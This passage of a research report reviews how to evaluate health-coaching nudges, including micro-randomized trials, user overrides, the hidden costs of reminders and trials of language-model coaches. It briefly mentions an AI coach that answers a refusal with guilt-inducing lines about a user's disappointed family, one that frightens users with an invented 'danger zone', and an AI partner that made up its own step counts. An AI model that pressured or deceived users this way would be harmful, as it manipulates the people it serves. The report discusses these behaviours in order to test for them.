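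Suppose a lunchtime prompt leads someone to take 35 more steps in the next half hour but 30 fewer after dinner. Of the step counts below, only the 253 steps and the gain of 35 come from HeartSteps, and the rest are invented.

| Period | Average steps with the prompt | Average steps without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half hour after lunchtime prompt ($k=1$) | 288 | 253 | +35 |
| Half hour in mid-afternoon ($k=2$) | 240 | 240 | 0 |
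| Half hour of evening commute ($k=3$) | 410 | 410 | 0 |
| Half hour after dinner ($k=4$) | 270 | 300 | −30 |
| Total | 1,208 | 1,203 | +5 |

An analysis of the half hour after a prompt would correctly show a gain of 35 steps, but the gain over the whole day is only five. With three such prompts a day, the coach would appear to add 105 steps but would actually add 15.

These half hours also don't cover the whole day, so a walk she skips at four in the afternoon, between two of the periods, won't show up in the table. Because the wristband counts steps all day, researchers can instead use every step from the prompt until midnight as the outcome, or include the next day in case people rest then.

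The longer total is much noisier. Suppose that half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 400 and totals for the rest of the day have one of 2,500. If suggestions are sent with a probability of 0.6, a rough calculation that treats randomizations as independent shows that detecting a gain of 35 steps in the half hour requires about 4,300 randomizations. Detecting the same gain over the rest of the day requires about 167,000, and detecting the true total gain of five steps requires over eight million. A trial the size of HeartSteps, which had 7,770 possible decision points, could detect a large compensation, such as people skipping a whole evening walk, but it couldn't distinguish a total gain of 35 steps from one of five.

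A longer window also contains more prompts. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) describes an extreme case, Sense2Stop, which randomizes every minute and measures whether a person has a stress episode in the next 120 minutes. Each window therefore includes 119 further chances of a prompt.

When more prompts can arrive before the outcome is measured, a prompt's effect can be defined in two ways. Boruvka and colleagues include the influence of later prompts, sent as the trial would have sent them. Lin and Qian compare one prompt followed by no others with no prompts at all. This isolates the effect of a single prompt, and Golbus and colleagues used a comparison of this kind for the 24-hour dietary outcome in myBPmyLife. However, few windows may be free of later prompts. In HeartSteps, a person who was always available had four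 more decision points before the next day's lunch, each with a 40% chance of no prompt, so all four would pass without a prompt only 2.6% of the time.

*Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* (Choi, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week trial of walking messages for 49 adults aged 40 or over. A walking suggestion did not significantly change steps over the next four hours (p = .55), but that window may have been too short. In interviews, participants described the messages as reminders for the whole day.

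The trial also randomized people once, at the start, to get their suggestions with or without a funny animated image of an animal. Those who got the images walked 1,834 more steps a day (p = .05). This does not contradict the result for the four hours, which came from comparing a message with no message rather than two kinds of message. But the figure is hard to believe, because daily steps across all participants rose by only 80 from before the trial to after it. A difference of 1,834 would mean that people without the images began walking much less, or that the two groups already differed at the start.

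### The effect of one prompt on the final outcome

To find out whether prompts build a lasting habit, researchers need an outcome from the end of the trial. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines what one prompt contributes to it:

$$\tau(t)=E\left[\,Y(\text{schedule, with a prompt at }t)-Y(\text{schedule, with silence at }t)\,\right]$$

$Y$ is the distal outcome, measured once. The distal effect compares two cases, one where the system sends a prompt at $t$ and one where it stays silent. Both follow the trial's schedule before and after $t$. People who are unavailable at $t$ get no prompt in either case, so they count as a difference of zero. If a prompt leads people to be unavailable more often afterwards, they miss later prompts that might have helped, which lowers the distal effect but not the immediate one.

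The distal effect also reflects burden, as one of Qian's examples shows. To illustrate with numbers, suppose that each prompt adds 20 steps to the final daily average, but each pair of consecutive prompts subtracts 10. A prompt in the middle of the trial can form a pair with a prompt just before it and another just after it. If the probability of a prompt at each opportunity is 0.3, the average effect of that middle prompt is $20-2\times0.3\times10=14$ steps. The effect falls to eight steps at a probability of 0.6, and to zero if the system prompts at every opportunity.

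Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, with average daily steps in week six as the distal outcome. Averaged over the first five weeks, the estimated effect of one suggestion was 69 more steps per day (interval −107 to 245). For the first suggestion, the estimate was 344 steps (−74 to 761), and it fell by 3.4 steps with each further decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian takes this to suggest that early suggestions matter more for habits and recommends that designers concentrate support at the beginning.

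These estimates hardly support the recommendation, though it may still be sensible. All three intervals include zero, and the best guesses are implausibly large. A suggestion that adds 35 steps in the next half hour is unlikely to add 344 steps to every day five weeks later. If the effects of all the suggestions added up, then suggestions at 60% of 175 decision points, each adding 69 steps, would add over 7,000 steps a day. The average participant in myBPmyLife walked only slightly more than that in a whole day.

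The intervals are so wide because there were only 37 people, and each has only one week six. Qian therefore has to compare each person with others who happened to get different suggestions, whereas an analysis of half hours compares each person with themselves.

Week six is also an imperfect measure of habit, as Qian points out, because the app was still sending suggestions. The effect of an early suggestion might have been different if the suggestions had stopped after week five.

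A further method asks how much of a prompt's distal effect comes from the action it immediately produces. Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, splits the total like this:

$$\theta^{11}-\theta^{00}=(\theta^{11}-\theta^{10})+(\theta^{10}-\theta^{00})$$

The first number in each superscript shows whether the app sends a suggestion at $t$ (1) or not (0). The second shows whether the person's steps in the next half hour are those she would take with a suggestion (1) or without one (0). So $\theta^{10}$ is the average final outcome if the app sends the suggestion and her steps in the next half hour are those she would take without it, but its effects by other routes remain.

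Suppose the averages in week six are 7,040 steps a day for $\theta^{11}$, 7,010 for $\theta^{10}$ and 7,000 for $\theta^{00}$. Of the total effect of 40 steps, 30 come through the walk she takes straight away and 10 through other routes, such as a walk the next morning because she remembered the message. In myBPmyLife, a similar analysis could test whether notifications worked by bringing people to the app, and Golbus and colleagues suggest work of this kind.

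In the HeartSteps data, Qian found that the part of the effect that passes through immediate steps became relatively more important over time. But data from the same 37 people could not establish the total effect, so this finding is little evidence of how habits form. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both immediate and later walking, which randomization can't guarantee because the trial randomizes suggestions, not walks. If a woman is training for a charity walk and the researchers don't know it, she will walk more both after the suggestion and in week six, and the analysis may wrongly attribute the later walking to the earlier walking.

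### What to randomize once and what to randomize every day

None of these methods replaces a comparison of people who used different versions of a coach for months, and the right study design depends on the research question.

| What researchers randomize | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | Does a prompt at this moment change what people do soon afterwards? | walking suggestions in HeartSteps |
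| A policy, once per person | Which way of running the coach works better over months? | rest days in BariFit |
| The whole program or a control, once per person | Does the program improve health more than the alternative? | blood pressure in myBPmyLife |
| The next step for people who haven't responded | What should the coach do when its first approach fails? | an email or a health coach in M-Bridge |
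| Both prompts and policies | Does the effect of a prompt depend on the policy around it? | prompts and program timing in M-Bridge |

Researchers can answer several of these questions with one trial. Besides randomizing rest days, BariFit randomly assigned each person, once, a formula for calculating their step goal from their last ten days of steps. Some people's formula gave fairly even goals, while others' gave more varied ones. The outcome for both comparisons was average daily steps over the whole trial.

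The BariFit team randomized its messages repeatedly. At every decision point, a walking suggestion and an anti-sedentary suggestion each had a 0.15 probability of being sent, and each morning the system sent a reminder to log food with probability 0.5. The team judged the activity suggestions by steps in the next 30 minutes and the reminders by whether people logged food that day. The daily step goal also changes over time, but the team wanted to know which of two complete rules for setting it was better, so a single randomization was right. To learn on which days a higher goal helps, they would have had to randomize the goals daily.

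BariFit's distal outcome was weight, yet all four of these comparisons used steps or food logs. They could show that a version of the program gets people walking more, but not that it keeps their weight down.

myBPmyLife also combined two levels, but it had no group that used the app without notifications. With such a group, the trial could have shown whether the notifications contributed to the 489 extra steps by any route, however slow. It would not need to specify the route or guess how long the effect takes to appear. The cost is more participants, because each person counts once in this comparison.

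*Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs* (Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey, 2026) describes M-Bridge, a trial to reduce heavy drinking among 591 first-year college students. Researchers randomly assigned students to receive a web-based program either before the autumn semester or during its first month. The students then reported their drinking every two weeks. Researchers randomized the 158 whose reports indicated heavy drinking a second time, to receive either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to chat with an online health coach.

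Alongside this, a micro-randomized trial varied whether the prompts asking students to complete their reports stressed the benefit to the student or the benefit to others. Researchers can therefore ask which kind of prompt works better on average, or which works better if the program starts early and heavy drinkers get the email. The answers could differ because a student who has just finished the program may respond to a reminder of the benefit to others, while one who has not started it may ignore the same reminder.

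Li and colleagues give a method for estimating both kinds of effect together and report signs that the parts of M-Bridge interact. They develop the method for drinking in each two-week period and leave similar combined effects on final outcomes to future work. For the health coach, the trial has only about 79 students per option. It also never withheld a prompt, so it can compare two ways of asking students to report their drinking but can't show whether asking helps.

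## What it means when users postpone, mute or switch off prompts

A user who pauses her walking coach for the afternoon may be in a meeting, may be tired of the coach, or may like it but not want to walk that day. Her step count won't show which reason applies. Researchers often treat such refusals as missing data, but in many trials they are the only direct sign of what users think of the prompts.

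### What a phone records

| What happens | What it may mean | What researchers can see |
|---|---|---|
| The phone is in a bag | nothing about the prompt | no response |
| She reads the prompt and does nothing | she can't, won't or will walk later | no response |
| She swipes the prompt away | refusal, or tidying the screen | often nothing |
| She taps "not today" | she declines this prompt | a refusal with a time, if the app has such a button |
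| She pauses prompts for some hours | she wants none for now | the pause and its length |
| She blocks the app in the phone's settings | she wants no more prompts | nothing, unless the app checks the setting |
| She deletes the app | she is leaving, for whatever reason | no further use |

Swiping away a prompt is deliberate, but it is hard to classify because people also swipe away messages they have read and liked. Bell and colleagues could not detect swipes in Drink Less because they had data only on the screens people opened inside the app. Researchers may not know whether a prompt arrived at all. In myBPmyLife, the system selected an average of 0.96 notifications per person per day, and Golbus and colleagues presumed that people received 0.79 of them, after allowing for times when they were unavailable.

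In the Drink Less trial, Bell and colleagues turned off the app's own notification control so that all participants would get their assigned schedule. Participants could still block notifications in their phone's settings, or withdraw from the trial and get the standard version of the app. Turning off the control protected the comparison between schedules, but it also removed the clearest record of who wanted the messages to stop.

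Designers also decide what happens when a user doesn't answer. In HeartSteps II, the app proposes an activity goal for the coming week, and the user can raise or lower it in a weekly review. Spruijt-Metz and colleagues explain that if she clears the review without answering, the app sets the goal anyway, at 20 minutes more than she managed that week, up to a limit of 150 minutes. The app treats no answer as acceptance, even though she may have meant to refuse the goal.

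### When a refusal counts as unavailability

HeartSteps participants could turn off suggestions for one, two, four or eight hours. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* explains that this gave them some control over delivery. The trial counted participants as unavailable while suggestions were off, so the reported 14% increase in steps applies only to suggestions sent when participants had not turned them off.

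The researchers were right not to send suggestions during a pause, even though this left them without evidence of what suggestions do then. To get that evidence, they would have had to send suggestions to people who had just asked for none. A company that copies the suggestions should therefore keep the pause button too.

Leaving out paused moments can also make a coach's effect look steady when it is falling. Suppose 100 people use a coach, and nobody pauses it in the first month. Each prompt adds 50 steps for 60 of them and none for the other 40, who find it irritating. By the third month, the 60 have become used to the prompts and walk only 35 extra steps, while 30 of the irritated users keep the coach paused all the time. If the remaining 10 still gain nothing, the average among people who haven't paused the coach is 30 extra steps per prompt in both months.

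| | Month 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who respond to prompts | 60 | 60 |
| Extra steps per prompt for each of them | 50 | 35 |
| Irritated users who are still available | 40 | 10 |
| Average effect among available users | 30 | 30 |
| Average effect across all 100, counting paused users as zero | 30 | 21 |

The average among available users is 60 × 50 ÷ 100 = 30 steps in the first month and 60 × 35 ÷ 70 = 30 steps in the third. It stays the same even though, by the third month, everyone who responds is responding less and three users in ten have refused prompts altogether.

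The estimate of 30 steps is correct for people who still accept prompts. To find the coach's effect across everyone who started, researchers can multiply it by the share of moments that were available (0.7), which gives 21 steps. They should report both figures and separate the moments that users had paused from those lost to driving or a flat battery, since only the pauses are refusals.

If the 30 irritated users had instead blocked notifications in their phone's settings, and the app hadn't checked for this, the researchers would have kept randomizing them. The estimated effect would have dropped from 30 steps to 21, and the researchers could have mistaken the whole drop for habituation. Drink Less had this weakness, because people who blocked notifications stayed in the analysis. The same user behaviour can therefore leave the estimated effect steady in one trial and make it decline in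 another.

Some researchers exclude such users from their analysis. The JOOL trial left out everyone who had notifications switched off. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalysed the first HeartSteps trial without the users who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 of the 37. This is reasonable for studying how active users respond, but a company shouldn't apply the results to everyone who installs its app.

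### Three readings of an override

A user who postpones, mutes or switches off a prompt may find that the prompts distract her, irritate her or make her feel guilty more than they help. If so, the remedy is to send fewer. She may instead want prompts but have received this one at a bad time, in which case the remedy is to send them at different hours. Or she may be exercising her autonomy by using the controls to choose when the coach can influence her, and then the coach may not need to change.

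The pattern of overrides offers some clues about why a user makes them. If a woman pauses the coach for an hour at two o'clock every Tuesday and responds to the next prompt, she probably has a weekly meeting. If she chooses the eight-hour pause every morning, she has in effect switched the coach off. If she pauses it on Saturday, goes for a long hike and welcomes the prompts again on Monday, she seems to be deciding for herself when to use the coach.

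Randomization gives stronger evidence about why a user overrides prompts. Researchers can randomly vary the number of prompts from week to week while keeping them at hours the user has chosen. If she overrides a larger share in weeks with more prompts, the likely reason is the burden of receiving so many. Researchers can also keep the number fixed and randomly vary the hours. If she overrides a smaller share at some hours, timing was at least part of the problem.

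Autonomy is harder to test as an explanation for overrides, because it implies only that some will continue when prompts are few and well timed. Researchers would have to ask people why they overrode a prompt. The app could ask after one in five overrides, chosen at random, with "I'd rather decide this myself" among the possible answers and an easy way to skip the question. Asking every time would make overriding tedious, and people might do it less.

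These readings can all be true of the same person. Someone who mutes a coach because it irritates her is also exercising her autonomy. Evaluators can also ask whether she would still want the mute button if the prompts stopped irritating her.

### Reminders that raise donations and departures

Economists have studied unwanted prompts more closely than most health researchers have, and some have tried to estimate their cost in money. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports experiments with a Danish charity that e-mailed previous donors. In the first experiment, everyone got an e-mail asking for a donation within ten days. About half were randomly assigned to also get a reminder a week later if they had neither donated nor unsubscribed by then.

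| | One e-mail | E-mail and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Donated | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The reminder group had 16 more donors and 132 more departures, or about eight extra departures for each extra donor. The increase in departures is far too large to be due to chance, while the increase in donations is less certain (p = .066). A charity that counted only donations would have judged the reminder a success and missed the departures.

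However, annoyance may not explain all the extra unsubscribes. The reminder also gave people a second unsubscribe link. An equally annoyed person in the other group would have had to go back to a week-old e-mail to find one.

The second experiment avoids this problem, because everyone got one e-mail with one link. Damgaard and Gravert sent an appeal to about 43,500 people and varied a single sentence. They told one group that the charity sends e-mails about once a month, and another that it would send only one in the next three months. In the first group 0.49% (71 people) unsubscribed, compared with 0.30% (44 people) in the second, and donations hardly differed. This is good evidence that people refuse prompts partly because they expect future ones to be a nuisance, since the appeal and its timing were otherwise the same.

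The difference did not last. After the next e-mail, four weeks later, 90 people in the group promised fewer e-mails unsubscribed, compared with 70 in the group told to expect one a month. Over both e-mails, 134 and 141 people unsubscribed, respectively. The numbers are small, but the promise seems to have delayed people from unsubscribing more than it prevented them from doing so.

The charity also asked people why they were unsubscribing. After the second e-mail, more of them said they disliked being asked directly than said they got too many e-mails. Several wrote comments like "I decide myself, when I want to give." These people may be willing to donate and object only to someone else choosing the time, which fits the autonomy reading. But these answers come only from people who left, and those who stayed may see the matter differently.

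To estimate the cost of a reminder, Damgaard and Gravert built a model in which people stay on the mailing list as long as the satisfaction they expect from giving when reminded outweighs the annoyance of the messages. The model matched the observed unsubscribe rate when they set the annoyance of each message at about 13 Danish kroner ($2.35). This estimate depends on strong assumptions. They gave everyone the same annoyance cost, although only about one person in 200 unsubscribed, and assumed that people plan a year ahead and never donate without a reminder.

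Whether the average recipient gains or loses also depends on the details of the model. In the 2016 draft, an e-mail left recipients 1.69 kroner worse off on average. In the published version, as reported in Damgaard's *A decade of nudging* (2020), it left them 1.50 kroner better off. Each donor gained satisfaction worth 1,191 kroner, and everyone else lost 13 kroner. These figures imply that only about one recipient in 80 gained anything.

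In the published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) conclude that ignoring the hidden cost of 13 kroner would overstate the benefit to recipients by a factor of ten, because the average gain would appear to be about 14.5 kroner instead of 1.5. The charity's result ranged from a loss of 2.19 kroner per person to a gain of 1.33, depending on how much weight it gave to donations it would lose later.

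### What people would pay to keep or avoid a nudge

Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured the value of a nudge more directly. They studied home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, the experiment covered 19,929 households in New York State, and a randomly chosen half got up to four reports during the winter of 2014–15.

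The last report came with a survey that offered choices between money and another year of reports. For example, a household could choose four more reports and a $9 check, or a $10 check and no reports. Anyone who chose the reports valued them at $1 or more. Other choices let people give up money to avoid the reports. The utility then sent checks and reports according to the answers, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

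Households were willing to pay $2.80 on average for another year of reports, but their valuations varied widely. One in five would have paid at least $9, while 34% did not want the reports even for free. The average value fell by $0.69 when the survey reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the reports, but some people found it unpleasant. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

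The reports produced a gain of $0.77 per household after all costs, including the money and time that households spent on saving energy and the discomfort they put up with. Allcott and Kessler calculate that the usual evaluation method, which ignores these costs to households, overstates the gain by a factor of 3.7. Their 2016 draft gave a gain of $0.49 and a factor of six, so the exact figures depend on the assumptions, but both versions found a benefit much smaller than the usual method would show.

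*Home energy reports deliver real savings* (2026), from the US energy-efficiency group ACEEE, found that home energy reports still change behaviour at roughly the same rate as when they were new. Average electricity savings ranged from 0.31% to 2.29% in evaluations published in 2023 and 2024. If other utilities' customers are at all like those in New York, a nudge can remain effective for years while a large minority would prefer not to get it.

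Researchers could offer similar choices to users of a walking coach. After a month, they might ask each user to choose between another month with prompts and $5 or another month without prompts and $6, along with other such pairs, and then carry out one of the user's choices at random. The answers would show how strongly each person wants or dislikes the prompts, which muting can't show. Allcott and Kessler (2016) point out in the draft that converting avoidance into dollars takes further assumptions, whereas their method gives a dollar amount directly.

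But how much people will pay depends on what they believe, so a user might pay more for a coach because it frightened her with the invented "danger zone".

### Why few overrides may not mean contentment

A low override rate is weak evidence that users welcome the prompts if refusing them takes effort. Households in the energy study kept getting reports unless they contacted the utility, and for many of the 34% who didn't want them, that was probably more trouble than throwing away a few letters. Allcott and Kessler found inertia so strong that they expected too few people to sign up if the reports were offered only on request.

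Extra steps may also stop people who have already decided to refuse. In the charity's second experiment, the unsubscribe link led to a page that asked for a reason and a confirmation. Of the 222 people who clicked the link, 167 finished unsubscribing. The other 55 may have changed their minds or given up.

The rate can also fall because the people most likely to refuse have already left. Across both groups, 2.9% unsubscribed in the charity's first experiment, but only 0.38% in the second, two years later. Damgaard and Gravert suggest that many who disliked the e-mails had left in the meantime.

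People must also notice a control before they can use it. A third group in the second experiment learned that a donor would match gifts made in response to the next e-mail. When that e-mail came, 97 of them unsubscribed, compared with 70 in the group without such an announcement (p = .04). Damgaard and Gravert think the announcement led more people to open the e-mail, where they found the unsubscribe link, instead of deleting it unread.

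Users may also stop overriding prompts because they have given up. A woman who taps "not today" on Monday and gets the same prompt on Tuesday may conclude that tapping is pointless. She will then stop, and in the company's data she will look satisfied. Offering her a new control that plainly works would help distinguish resignation from contentment, because a contented user would have little reason to use it.

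A high override rate can be equally misleading. If every prompt has a pause button, people who like the coach may still press it several times a week.

### Studying overrides directly

Researchers can measure overriding as an outcome of a micro-randomized trial, alongside step counts. The act they measure must be possible whether or not the app has just sent a prompt. A user can tap "not today" only after receiving a prompt, so any prompt would appear to increase such refusals, much as the charity's reminder gave people a second unsubscribe link. Pausing, muting or deleting the app within 24 hours of each randomization are better outcomes to measure, provided the controls are always available.

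Because users rarely do these things, a trial needs many decision points to detect whether prompts make them more common. If people pause the app within a day of 2% of decision points with a prompt and 1% of those without one, a rough calculation that treats randomizations as independent gives about 4,600 decision points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer than HeartSteps had. For permanent muting, at rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the trial would need about 47,000.

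Researchers can also randomize how easy it is to override prompts. They might give 300 users a pause button on every prompt and make another 300 look for the same control in a menu. They should randomize each person only once, since people who have found a control remember where it is. If 20% of the button group pause the coach but only 3% of the menu group do, the menu group's low rate was not a sign of contentment. The trial should follow both groups for several months to see whether an easy pause keeps people who would otherwise have deleted the app or only delays their departure, as the promise of fewer e-mails seems to have done.

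Researchers should also check what an adaptive coach does after a refusal. Bell and colleagues suggest sending notifications when a person's pattern of use shows that she is at risk of disengaging. This could help someone who has forgotten the app, but someone who is withdrawing on purpose would get more prompts just as she tries to get away from them. The system would have to distinguish non-response from an override, and try again only after a non-response.

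Repeated prompts may also have unwanted effects on other behavior. The Smithsonian Institution sent its members up to eight rounds of reminders to renew. Damgaard reports that 23.2% responded to the first round and far fewer to later ones. In an analysis that compared members with themselves over time, their extra donations the next year were about $0.71 lower for each additional round they had needed before renewing. Members may have given less to make up for a renewal they had felt pushed into. But the Smithsonian did not randomize the rounds, and someone short of money might both renew late and give less.

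A system can put more pressure on users even if nobody intended it to. Bidargaddi and colleagues report that in the JOOL trial, the app skipped anyone who was unavailable and checked again at the next of six daily times. A coach that handled "not now" this way might ask again within an hour.

The dosage rule from HeartSteps V2 could have a similar result. If someone who usually gets three suggestions a day pauses the app for eight hours and misses three decision points, her dosage falls from about 12 to about 10. The algorithm then estimates that another suggestion would do less harm, so it becomes more likely to send one. That is reasonable if she only needed a rest, but the algorithm does not account for her refusal.

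Researchers can test how a coach responds to a refusal without sending anyone an extra prompt. They can copy a user's record, add a refusal to one copy, run the software on both, and compare the chance of a prompt over the following week. For a coach based on a language model, they can also generate a few hundred messages from each copy and ask people who don't know which copy a message came from to rate how much pressure it applies. In the invented example from the start of this report, the copy with "not today" would produce the lines about the user's disappointed family.

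## What trials of conversational AI coaches have found

Researchers have been testing coaches built on large language models for only a few years, often without measuring whether users' behaviour changed. In *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching*, Lai, Lai and colleagues found 20 evaluations published between March 2023 and July 2025 and gave them a median score of 2.5 out of five for rigour. Studies earned points for features such as real user data, a validated questionnaire or a comparison, so a study could score five without showing that anyone exercised more.

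### Activity, beliefs and liking

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 people, most of them inactive, to use the Bloom exercise app for four weeks with or without its language model. Both versions had weekly plans, notifications and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people completed their plans. In the version without the model, people made their plans from menus, and the notifications came from templates. Everyone had already worn an Apple Watch for three months, so the researchers had a record of their earlier activity.

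| | With the language model (26 people) | Without it (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share active for 150 minutes a week, before and during the study | 31%, then 74% | 41%, then 71% |
| Belief that one's current activity is good for one's health (5-point scale) | up 1.2 | up 0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity (5-point scale) | up 1.4 | up 1.0 |
| Enjoyment of exercise (5-point scale) | up 0.3 | up 0.2 |
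| Confidence in being able to exercise regularly | no change | no change |
| Time in the app on day 1 and day 28 | 428 and 146 seconds | 126 and 12 seconds |

On average, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. This before-and-after figure doesn't show that either version works, and the comparison between the groups is better evidence. The increase was 692 steps smaller with the language model, and the published standard error implies an interval from about 1,540 fewer steps to 155 more. Jörke and colleagues call this inconclusive because the study was small. But the interval makes it unlikely that the language model produced a much larger immediate gain in steps than the other version.

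James Landay, one of the senior researchers, told Stanford HAI that features like the garden made the comparison app hard to beat. The trial therefore tested what a language model adds to a good app, which is a harder test than a comparison with no app.

The evidence that beliefs shifted is weaker than the headline claim. The groups differed by 0.4 points on the belief that one's activity is healthy and by only 0.1 on enjoyment. The team collected many survey measures and deliberately ran no significance tests on them. The interviews are consistent with a shift, since people with the chatbot talked more about forgiving themselves for missed sessions and counting gardening as exercise. But both groups mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications, and rarely the chat, with keeping them active.

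A longer trial also found that people could come to like an AI partner without walking more. Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026), in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, recruited 280 people from a student volunteer pool in Lausanne. Participants exercised for three months alone, with another participant, or with Alex, an AI partner that ran on GPT-4o and appeared as either a human or a cyborg. Alex messaged its partner at 1 pm if they had not been in touch for a day. It also reported its own daily steps, which the model made up to set a suitable challenge. Participants knew that Alex was an AI.

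No kind of partner led to significantly higher step counts than exercising alone. Steps fell in every group from late October to late January, and they fell about twice as much with Alex as without a partner (0.21 against 0.11, in units that appear to be standard deviations). Silacci and colleagues list their prediction that partners would increase steps as "partially supported" because the change with Alex differed significantly from the change in the solo group, but steps fell more with Alex, which is the opposite of what they predicted.

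The researchers then switched off the app's features and counted steps for three more months. Steps rose above their starting level by 0.22 in the solo group, and by 0.10 and 0.02 in the two groups that previously had Alex. Pairs of humans walked more than the cyborg group, but most of that gap existed before anyone had a partner. All these figures come from the 128 people who supplied data for the full six months. The other 54% dropped out, which may explain some of the differences.

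People nevertheless rated their bond with Alex at 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and their bond with a human partner at 2.5 to 2.7. Alex always answered, while some human partners never wrote to each other.

Messages written by a language model also get better ratings than fixed ones. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, ran a 30-day trial with four types of daily message, such as messages about the benefits of activity or the costs of inactivity. They compared five ways of producing them:

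- chance picked the type, and the wording was fixed
- a bandit algorithm picked the type, and the wording was fixed
- a language model picked the type and wrote the message
- a language model did both with the last ten days of messages and responses to draw on
- a bandit picked the type and a language model wrote the message.

Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively. They found the language model's messages substantially more acceptable than the other messages, including when a bandit algorithm had picked the message type. Only some participants completed the questionnaires before and after, and the estimated changes in motivation were small and noisy, so there was little evidence that motivation changed. The language model's messages may have been rated higher because only the model could respond to the few words participants wrote each day about their situation, rather than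 because its messages were better written.

### Two trials with better results

An experiment on saving energy did find a change in behaviour. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent weekly messages to 233 students living in Beijing dormitories. One group got a link to a text report on their electricity and hot water use, and another got the report as an image in the chat. A third got the image plus suggestions a language model had tailored to each student's habits, with estimated savings.

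Over five weeks, the group with suggestions used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than the text group (p = .014), and its saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. The result for hot water was less certain (9.8 points, p = .087). The image alone made no clear difference, so the savings probably came from the suggestions. But no group got suggestions written in advance by a person, so an ordinary list of tips might have worked as well. The lack of such a comparison may be why the result looks better than Bloom's, whose comparison group already had plans and reminders. The electricity analysis also covers only 169 of the students, who read their own usage figures and reported them to the chatbot.

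The most substantial clinical result comes from *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), a trial of 368 adults who were overweight and had prediabetes (raised blood sugar that is not yet diabetes). Half were referred to a fully automated program and half to one with human coaches. Participants succeeded if, after 12 months, they had lost enough weight, lost slightly less but become active enough, or lowered their blood sugar enough. According to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group succeeded. The one-sided 95% confidence interval included a success rate up to 8.2 percentage points lower for the AI program, which was within the margin the researchers had accepted.

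*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that more people started the AI program than the comparison program (93% vs. 83%), and more completed it (64% vs. 50%). An automated program can start immediately and needs no appointments, which may matter as much as the quality of its coaching.

*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) describes the app in this trial, Sweetch, as using a learning algorithm to adapt its push notifications to data such as location, calendar and weight. The trial did not test conversation, although *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* classifies it as "conversational/adaptive AI". Participants most often named weight tracking, activity tracking and the digital scale as helpful. The trial supports automated coaching as a package, but gives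 little evidence of what a language model would add. It also had no group without a program, so the claim that Sweetch prevents diabetes depends on earlier evidence that human coaching does.

### People follow AI advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. But according to the paper's summary, the advice had no significant lasting effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

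The 75% may include people who would have done the same thing without the AI's advice, such as someone who was already about to phone her sister, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect. To find the effect, researchers could randomly give each person one of two sensible suggestions and ask everyone about both actions. If 75% of the people advised to phone a relative did so, compared with 60% of those advised to do something else, the advice led an extra 15 in 100 people to phone.

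Comparing advice with casual conversation may also hide a benefit that both groups shared. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after journaling for the same length of time. Still, if casual conversation does as much for well-being as advice, the advice itself has not helped, at least on that measure.

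Results over several weeks are mixed. In their month-long trial of warmer and colder AI, Kirk and colleagues also randomized the topic. People who discussed emotional issues ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11), but it did not appear after a single conversation. By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial at three US institutions, reports better mood and less loneliness among students who used Flourish. This is the wellness app whose farewells contained no emotional pressure in the companion study. Flourish steers conversations towards short well-being exercises, which a general chatbot doesn't do by default.

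Repeated use can also change how people see the AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions had information about the person from a survey or earlier conversations, and one had none. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personal information did. A single-session test of a coach would therefore miss some of its influence. However, everyone in this trial talked to an AI, so the changes over the five days could partly come from answering the same questions every day.

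### When a model writes each message

Since a language model may never send the same message twice, what researchers can repeat is the system instruction, meaning the text that tells the model how to behave. The average outcome under instruction $g$ is

$$\mu(g)=E\left[\sum_m p(m\mid g,h)\,y(m,h)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the person's history, including her earlier replies, and $p(m\mid g,h)$ is the probability that the model writes message $m$ under instruction $g$. The term $y(m,h)$ is the expected step count after the message, and $E$ averages over people and histories. The effect of one instruction compared with another is the difference between their values of $\mu$.

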